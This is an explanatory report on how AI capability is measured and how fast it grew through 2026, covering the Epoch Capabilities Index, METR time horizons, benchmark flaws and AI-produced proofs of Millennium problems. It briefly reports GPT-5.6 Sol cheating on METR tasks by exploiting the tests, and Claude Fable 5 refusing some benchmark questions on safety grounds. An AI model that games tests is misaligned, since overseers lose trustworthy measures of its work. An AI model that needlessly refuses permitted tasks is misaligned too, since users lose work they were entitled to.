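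Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. Epoch AI writes that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This follows from the formula, in which 10 points always multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, about 8 for ARC-AGI and 2.2 for WeirdML. Equal gains are not necessarily equally useful, though. Going from 140 to 150 might let a model finish a job it used to get wrong, and the next 10 points might then add nothing for a buyer who only needs that job done.

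A single overall score also hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone.

### The record since GPT-4

The table lists some models that set a record when they came out, with Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no interval because they define the scale.

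| Release | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | – |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | – |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
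| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

GPT-6 Astra raised the record to 166 two days after Epoch AI took these figures.

The record has risen much faster since 2024. Epoch AI first dated the change to April 2024, with growth of about 8 points a year before then and 15 afterwards. Its newer analysis starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Since then, the record has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length before they answer.

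There is no sign of a second acceleration so far. A straight line fitted to the record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 predicts a score of 165.3 for the day Astra came out, close to its actual 166. From GPT-5 to Astra, the record rose 16 points in 13 months, or about 15 a year. But the 90% interval around the prediction runs from 162 to 171, so a moderate change could go undetected. If growth had jumped from 14 to 20 points a year in June 2026, the record would have been only about 1.4 points higher by September. The public series also can't cover models that companies keep private, though Anthropic has its own internal version of the index.

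Artificial Analysis' index shows a different pattern over the same months. In its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the new model scored 61 points in September, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from July, while Lee has Astra 4 points ahead of Sol on the ECI. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5 points in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Anyone who followed only this index might have reported a plateau in September and a leap in November. Its scores are also hard to join into a long series, because Artificial Analysis had switched to a new version by November, on which GPT-6 Astra scored about 57 instead of 61.

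### Testing for a break in trend

Ho and colleagues tested for a break by fitting a line that could bend once, at the date that best fit the data, and comparing the slopes before and after. They counted it as an acceleration if the slope at least doubled. In simulated data with a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling within two or three months. But when they simulated progress with no acceleration, it still found one 38% of the time on average. In the real data, it put the bend in April 2024, with the line 1.95 times as steep afterward, just short of the threshold. Because the method produces so many false positives, this result is weak evidence on its own.

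Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a tougher test to compare eight types of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to some date, used it to predict the next six months, measured the error, and repeated this with more data. A curve that merely fits the past well tends to do badly on this test.

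The ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. However, several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't show whether progress will now be steady, as the two lines imply, or keep accelerating, as the curves imply.

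The date of the break is less certain than its existence. According to Epoch AI, METR's measure sped up in October 2024, half a year after the ECI. The April 2024 date for the ECI is also odd, because the first reasoning models came out five months later. The likely explanation is that a line with a single bend cannot show a sudden jump. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above its line for other models on 12 September 2024, and the two lines meet around February 2024 if extended backwards. A method that forces them to meet will therefore put the change well before September, even if progress didn't speed up until then.

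### Three apparent stalls

The top score was flattest in the year after GPT-4's release. Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024 by only 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Since then, the lead has changed hands 17 times and the median leader has held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. New records now come more often and in smaller steps, so a single release tends to look less impressive even when progress is faster.

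#### Larger training runs in late 2024

In November 2024, The Information and Bloomberg reported that leading AI companies were getting disappointing results from larger training runs. According to The Information, OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 137.6 on the ECI, 11 points above GPT-4 but 5 below o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier.

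The companies had good reason to be disappointed by the diminishing returns to larger training runs, but the pattern was not new. Ho and colleagues found that ability rises with the logarithm of training computation, so every tenfold increase adds about the same amount. Their estimates for three families of Meta's Llama models imply a gain of roughly 7 to 11 ECI points per tenfold increase. If one such gain costs $10 million in computation, the next costs $100 million and the one after that $1 billion.

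But even the models without long reasoning were improving by about 6 points a year, and GPT-4.5 was 2 points above their trend line. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has since published a record of how its pre-training improved over time, measured by how well the resulting models predict text.

The frontier as a whole sped up because developers had turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* contrasts media reports of a slowdown with rapid gains in reasoning and research tasks. Ho and colleagues show that extending the old trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. The media reports were right that one method had become expensive, but wrong to forecast a slowdown in AI as a whole.

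#### GPT-5 in August 2025

GPT-5 disappointed many users, who had expected another leap like GPT-4. On Epoch AI's index, it scored 23.8 points above GPT-4 but only 2.5 points above the previous record, which OpenAI's o3-pro had set two months earlier. Nine other models had held the record between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users had already seen most of the improvement. Epoch AI re-estimates every score when new results come in, so an earlier edition of the index put these gaps at 24.2 and 2.0 points.

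At 14 points a year, two months of progress comes to about 2.3 points, so GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took less training computation than GPT-4.5, even though it scored 12 points higher, so it was a poor test of whether much larger training runs still improve models.

The better evidence for a stall came two months after the disappointment, in October 2025, when GPT-5 Pro set the next record at 150.3 points. The record had risen 3.2 points in almost six months, less than half the usual rate, and was near the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval. Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1 in November, GPT-5.2 Pro brought it back to the trend line in December, and by April 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro was above the line. The slow half-year turned out to be ordinary variation, which is also a reason for caution about any fast half-year.

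### How tests saturate

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Saturation can make steady progress look like a sudden jump followed by a stop. The table uses the ARC-AGI curve from Epoch AI's example. Ability rises by 10 points from each row to the next, which takes eight or nine months at the current rate.

| Ability (ECI) | Expected score | Gain |
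|---|---|---|
| 130 | 4% | – |
| 140 | 25% | 21 points |
| 150 | 72% | 47 points |
| 160 | 95% | 23 points |
| 170 | 99% | 4 points |

Judged by this benchmark alone, progress would seem to nearly stop after 160, although the models kept improving at the same rate. The curve is also flat at the bottom, so scores on a new test that every model fails can stay flat through years of progress.

Scores on new and harder tests have usually risen quickly. They would have stayed low if AI's abilities had levelled off. When ARC-AGI-2 replaced the original puzzles in March 2025, the best models scored a few percent, and by February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 77%.

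Progress was at least as fast on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems. The best model got about 5% at the tier's launch in July 2025. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% in early 2026, but by June Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra got 97.6% in September, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The first and last scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch AI corrected the problems in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

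ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar games, came out in March 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the same standard conditions. This rise is steeper than general progress would suggest. Astra is about 11 ECI points above Opus 4.6, and the benchmark would need a slope of about 0.5 for that difference to explain the rise, compared with 0.21 for the original ARC-AGI. Either the games are all of similar difficulty, so that models fail nearly all of them or pass most, or developers improved this skill faster than others. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

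Scores published since October 2026 show further gains. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten weeks after Fable 5.1. It scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software benchmark, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) cautions that such launch figures are the vendors' own claims. But Anthropic's results also include a business benchmark, AutomationBench, on which Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%.

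### One model, several scores

GPT-6 Astra has two official scores on ARC-AGI-3 from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, attributes the difference to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness passes the state of the game to the model, carries out the model's moves and manages what the model can remember.

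The lower score comes from a standard harness that works the same way for every developer's models. The foundation obtained the higher score using a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing context, the text a model has available at any moment. Managing context matters a lot in a long game, because a player who has worked out a rule by trial and error needs to remember it 50 moves later, and the harness influences which parts of the record stay in the context.

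Both runs used the same model, so the extra 37 points are not evidence of progress over time. The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with earlier models. Comparing the 99.9% score with Opus 5's 30.2% would mix progress in models with progress in harnesses, although buyers benefit from both. The 99.9% score is a better guide to what a well-equipped system built around Astra can do. It also contributed to claims that Astra is artificial general intelligence, but the foundation does not make that claim.

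Harness differences affect the ECI too, since many of its scores come from outside sources that test different models in different ways. Scores also depend on how much reasoning a model's effort setting allows. Fable 5.2 tops the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, but that is at its maximum effort setting. One setting lower, it ties with its closest rivals at 62, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Its apparent lead therefore comes from using more computation per answer.

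Scores can also depend on how testers count refusals. Claude Fable 5 declined some test questions for safety reasons, and the older Opus 4.8 could answer them in its place. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers counted those substitute answers, but dropped significantly when they scored refusals as failures. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic insisted on retaining the private questions.

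### Faulty tests and training for the test

Benchmarks can be faulty. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software, was for a long time the standard coding benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, the 27.6% that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had faulty checks that could reject a correct solution. These make up about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so even a perfect programmer might score only around 84%. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and it stopped using the benchmark to measure coding ability. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

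Bad checks lower scores and can make progress appear to stop when the remaining failures are caused by errors in the test. Contamination raises scores, so those above 84% on SWE-bench Verified could reflect memorized answers or luck as much as skill.

Such errors distort the trend mainly if they have grown over time. If contamination added 5 points to every model's ECI score, the slope wouldn't change. But the heavier tuning that Epoch AI suspects since 2024 could account for part of the acceleration. Developers can also publish only their most flattering results. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report bad scores as well as good ones.

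Training for the test can't easily explain all the gains. ARC-AGI-3, for example, keeps some of its games private, yet scores still rose within months. A narrower form of the objection is more convincing. Mathematics and programming dominate the three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration, and answers in both are easy to check automatically, which makes the subjects ideal for reinforcement learning.

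The fourth measure in its study, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. The comparison is weak because it includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models. But the result is what one would expect if progress had accelerated mainly on the tasks developers trained their models for.

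Models score much lower on professional work than on mathematics. *DAYJOB*, from the data company Surge AI, tests models on preparing taxes from a client's records, and counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets at least 95% of the grading criteria. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra passes 4.8%, half as many as Fable 5.1, although it has the higher ECI score. These low scores aren't evidence that progress has stalled, because a strict pass mark can hide a good deal of improvement and the test hasn't been run for long enough to show a trend.

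## The length of task a model can complete

METR's time horizon is measured in hours, a natural unit that most capability scores lack. METR rates each task by how long a skilled person needs for it, and each model by the length of task it can complete. Because the unit is fixed, METR can compare results from 2019 and 2026 and calculate a doubling time. The chart of these results may be the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially. An engineer at Google DeepMind called the benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

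### How METR calculates the horizon

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with 170 tasks from three collections. The easiest collection has 66 small steps from software work, each of which takes a person 1 to 30 seconds. The second has problems in programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The third has research engineering problems that each take an expert about eight hours.

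METR first times people with the relevant expertise and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model about eight times on every task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

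Suppose a model solves 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. One hour is four times 15 minutes and a quarter of four hours, so it is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. The curve therefore crosses 50% at one hour, and β is 1. The model's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. It should solve 94% of four-minute tasks and 6% of 16-hour tasks.

The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a task takes a person. The model may finish the task in a few minutes, and it can't necessarily do everything a person can do in an hour. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the method works because human time is a good guide to which tasks a model will fail.

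### Seven months, four months or 89 days

The horizon has grown from seconds to many hours in seven years:

| Release | Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds |
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| December 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
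| Early 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |

METR's original estimate was that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The new results gave several doubling times, depending on the first year counted:

| Models counted | Doubling time | Yearly factor | Where a 5-hour horizon would be after two years |
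|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 | 66 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 | about 240 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 | about 1,470 hours |

The rate in the first row gives tasks of less than two working weeks and the rate in the last gives tasks of about 37 weeks, although all three rates come from the same measurements. If progress sped up around 2024, the rate for the long period combines the old pace with the new one and understates the current pace. But the short period contains few models, so one lucky result at the end can skew its rate.

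Later estimates suggest that the doubling time was longer than 89 days. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon doubled every 4.2 months, and Anthropic gave a figure of about four months in June. METR also corrected its calculations in March, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index leads to a similar figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. At the 8 points a year that Epoch AI found for the period before April 2024, it would double every seven and a half months, which is close to METR's original estimate. The agreement is reassuring, but it is not independent evidence, because the rule comes from comparing the two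 measures on the same models.

The faster pace may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an online forum post with the same title as Epoch AI's page, attributes it to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning. Developers can no longer expand this training so quickly once it takes up a sizable share of computing budgets, so the post predicted a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would still leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have produced. Epoch AI's index showed no return to the slower pace by September 2026.

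### The case that the curve is bending

Exponential growth and the first half of an S-shaped curve look much the same. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well. They fitted the formula

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where d is a model's release date and γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, after which the curve starts to flatten. Their estimate of that point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

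The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the unit is minutes, as the size of the numbers suggests, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. But this comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues minimise errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon and so tries to minimise percentage errors. An error of five minutes is trivial for GPT-5 but larger than GPT-4's entire horizon, so the S-curve can be badly wrong about the early models with little effect on its mean squared error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors aren't directly comparable.

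Their second model is more interesting. It treats the horizon as the product of a model's basic ability b and a factor for its reasoning r:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Both b and r follow S-curves over time. In the fitted version, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several staggered S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last of them levels off. On this view, anyone who extends METR's straight line assumes that new methods will keep arriving in time to replace exhausted ones. That may well happen, and Ge and colleagues offer the S-curve as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

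Later models fairly clearly exceed the limit implied by the simple S-curve, which levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's original estimates were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released that July, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The ceiling should therefore be a little under three and a half hours. Ge and colleagues' data end with a model from 19 November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out days later, and METR put its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports.

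One noisy estimate couldn't show that the simple S-curve was wrong about when progress would level off, but the next models' much longer horizons did. METR tested these models on its revised tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon had risen from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3.6 hours. Raising the curve's ceiling in the same proportion would put it at about 5.4 hours. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours is more than twice that, though its confidence interval starts at 5.3 hours. Mythos's estimate of at least 16 hours is about three times the ceiling.

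The two-part model is harder to dismiss. In it, basic ability and reasoning can each at most double after their inflection points, so the horizon can grow less than fourfold after June 2026. At the recent pace, that limit would become visible within about eight months. Epoch AI's index was still on trend in September 2026, but three months is too short to detect a gradual flattening.

### Reliability and the meaning of an hour

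A tool that fails half the time is not reliable, and a user can't tell from a 50% horizon which tasks it will fail. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis raise this problem in *The latest AI scaling graph* as part of a wider attack on the measure. They praise METR's tasks but consider the vertical axis of its chart arbitrary. The time a person takes to count the words in a passage, for example, depends mostly on the passage's length. They think someone could assemble two reasonable sets of tasks, one averaging 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would score 50% on both.

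Horizons are much shorter when models must succeed 80% of the time, but they have also grown quickly, which is the best reply on reliability. The 80% horizon was 20 minutes for o3 and 25 for GPT-5, and Naam gives four hours for Mythos. That is a twelvefold increase from o3 in about a year, although some of it may come from METR's revised tasks.

The two series don't always move together, however. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, METR's original 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose only from 25 to 27 minutes. This means β in the logistic formula fell from about 0.8 to 0.6, so Opus 4.5's success rate declined more slowly than GPT-5's as tasks got longer. Measurement error may be part of the reason. METR (2026) explained in March that errors in the human times tend to lower the 80% horizons and to raise the 50% horizons of the most capable models. A commenter on the forum post pointed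 out that Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon looked like a leap, was roughly on the existing trend at 80%. The 80% series is probably safer for detecting a break in trend.

Even an 80% success rate is too low for many uses. The model in the worked example has a 50% horizon of one hour, but extending its curve gives a 99% horizon of only 36 seconds. This extrapolation is rough because a few faulty tasks can dominate results near 100%. How much unreliability matters depends on the work. A programmer can test code and restore a backup, but a failed attempt to steer a large ship is expensive even if someone notices quickly. Marcus's objection is therefore strongest where mistakes are expensive or hard to detect.

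The charge that time horizons are arbitrary is partly right about their length, but much less so about their growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If METR had overstated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the horizons would still double at the same rate.

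That rate could be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. This possibility has not been tested.

The same proportional increase in task length also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could account for some of the growth in time horizons between GPT-4 and o1, but not the growth since, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes by the end of 2024, and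 beyond that point the relationship is close to a straight line.

Marcus and Davis have a stronger case when they object to applying a chart about software to all mental work. METR scored its tasks from 0 to 16 for "messiness", or how much they lack the tidiness of a test. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none exceeded 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Few of the tasks, if any, involve working with other people. Horizons on real work can be far shorter. Naam puts the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks at about 16 minutes.

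### Why the measure failed in 2026

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs both tasks that the model fails and tasks that it solves. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that were hard enough. The revised set had 31 long tasks, but METR had timed people on only five of them and had to estimate how long the other 26 would take.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated horizon. Suppose β is 0.6 and the five longest tasks in a test each take people 16 hours. If a model solves three of them, the formula gives a horizon of about 31 hours. If it solves four, the horizon is about 160 hours. METR's actual estimates use all the tasks, which makes them somewhat more stable, but the longest tasks still strongly affect the result for a very strong model.

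The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein warning that the measurement is "extremely noisy". Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public would cut the model's horizon by 40%, to about seven hours. METR thought that correcting errors in the human times might lower the horizons of frontier models by around 30%, but couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

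By May, METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. The next problem was cheating, in which a model passes by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. That range spans more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

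Some people now estimate horizons from capability indexes instead. In a chart that Naam describes, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This assumes that the relationship between index points and task length holds for tasks longer than any used to check it.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with new tasks. These include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America, and some abilities continue to improve exponentially. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the weak results. Progress on tasks that a program can check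 may not carry over to work that needs judgment. Kinniment and colleagues themselves describe the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure".

### What forecasters expected

The fast scenario in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out that August, its horizon was 25 minutes. A commenter on tdo's post called this strong evidence against the scenario and didn't see how any model could reach eight times that length within the year. METR's estimates show none that did, and Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes. But Mythos reached four hours in early 2026, so this part of the forecast was only a few months too early. The scenario's next step looks much too fast. According to Naam, it had models completing tasks by late 2026 that take people months, while even Todd's extrapolation gives about one working week.

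The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts alongside forecasters with strong track records. In 2026 it concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

METR's own staff forecast progress reasonably well. In an informal poll around the end of 2025, they gave an average probability of 68% that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32. Mythos reached 16 hours within months. The old tasks can't be used to tell whether a model has passed 32 hours, because METR considers measurements reliable only up to 16.

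## What the models of 2026 have done, and whether it is transformative

METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models, so people who see a qualitative shift in AI tend to argue from individual achievements, the most striking of which are in mathematics. In February 2026, several AI models attempted First Proof, ten research problems that specialists had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes answers to such problems as hard to verify without expert review. Together the models solved perhaps eight, but they also wrote "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

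By the end of November, AI companies and their employees had announced results on three of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Before those announcements, mathematicians had solved only one.

### A blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. The prize question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. Real water can't do this, so a blowup would mean that the equations sometimes fail to describe real fluids.

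OpenAI announced on 8 September, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that about 10,000 AI agents had constructed a blowup. In the solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, which forms a vortex that gets thinner and faster without limit. The official problem allows such a force. The agents ran on an unreleased model and took about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step.

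The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, which would have taken a single agent 41 years at 100 tokens per second. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the cost of the computation at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

OpenAI's researchers directed the search. They began it after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to disprove it. When some agents solved a similar problem for fluids without internal friction, the researchers moved others from the remaining Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

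The agents relied heavily on earlier human work too. Quanta Magazine reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had found a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. Each of those solutions needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was too rough for the prize. The agents appear to have found a way to keep the combined force smooth.

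In the ordinary-technology view, OpenAI paid for a huge search that completed a human research programme. That is a fair description, but the two people who knew the method best had been unable to supply the missing step. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine.

Higher spending explains part of the leap from earlier results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, presented ten results on long-standing open problems. Willison (2026) understood that each cost less than $2,000, so the Navier–Stokes search cost over a thousand times as much. If the cost of this ability falls 5- to 13-fold a year, as in the studies of AI prices, a $5 million proof would cost between $30,000 and $200,000 two years later, which many research groups could afford.

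Willison also points out that OpenAI didn't disclose how many problems it had attempted without success. Without that number, a list of solved problems shows what a model can do at its best but little about how often it fails. Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, likewise gives no success rate when he calls it "almost child's play" for the best models to solve the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

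### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which become rarer, though irregularly, as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number. If the hypothesis is true, the actual count stays as close to that estimate as it can. Many published results assume the hypothesis is true, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

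Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at 500 lines an hour would take one person 17 years of full-time work. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) gives his account of working with Claude. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps that he doesn't yet fully understand. He warned that his summary of those parts "might make zero sense".

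That would mean Claude did a very large share of the mathematics, but the evidence for how the work was divided is the word of an Anthropic employee. The company also had a lot to gain. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce the proof, because the company's stock market debut was about to make news.

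The correctness of the proof doesn't depend on his word. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. They relied on four checks:

- Experts had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
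- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and not something easier under the same name.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check at the University of Waterloo covered all 175,187 files and found no errors.

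Human understanding is much further behind. Rubinstein is writing a readable account with the help of AI, but his 265-page second draft still relies on thirteen intermediate statements that it doesn't prove outright. Alpöge admits that his code "is full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler one. Frank Calegari, a number theorist who defended him, wrote that now "the work on RH can begin".

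The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the mathematician Eugenia Cheng compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest in the name of mountaineering. Her objection is about what mathematicians value, and many of them share it, since hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis and they mainly wanted to know why it was true. But the achievement is still out of the ordinary, because the AI showed a new ability by proving something no mathematician had been able to prove.

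### Yang–Mills theory and hundreds of other results

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. To solve the prize problem, mathematicians must show that the theory is logically sound, or "exists", and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI announced on 26 October that an unreleased model had proved the existence part in 1,147 pages. Five outside physicists convened by the company accepted the proof on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They confirmed that its Lean version, about a million lines long, addresses the right problem. They didn't claim to fully understand the written proof, and OpenAI hadn't published it by then.

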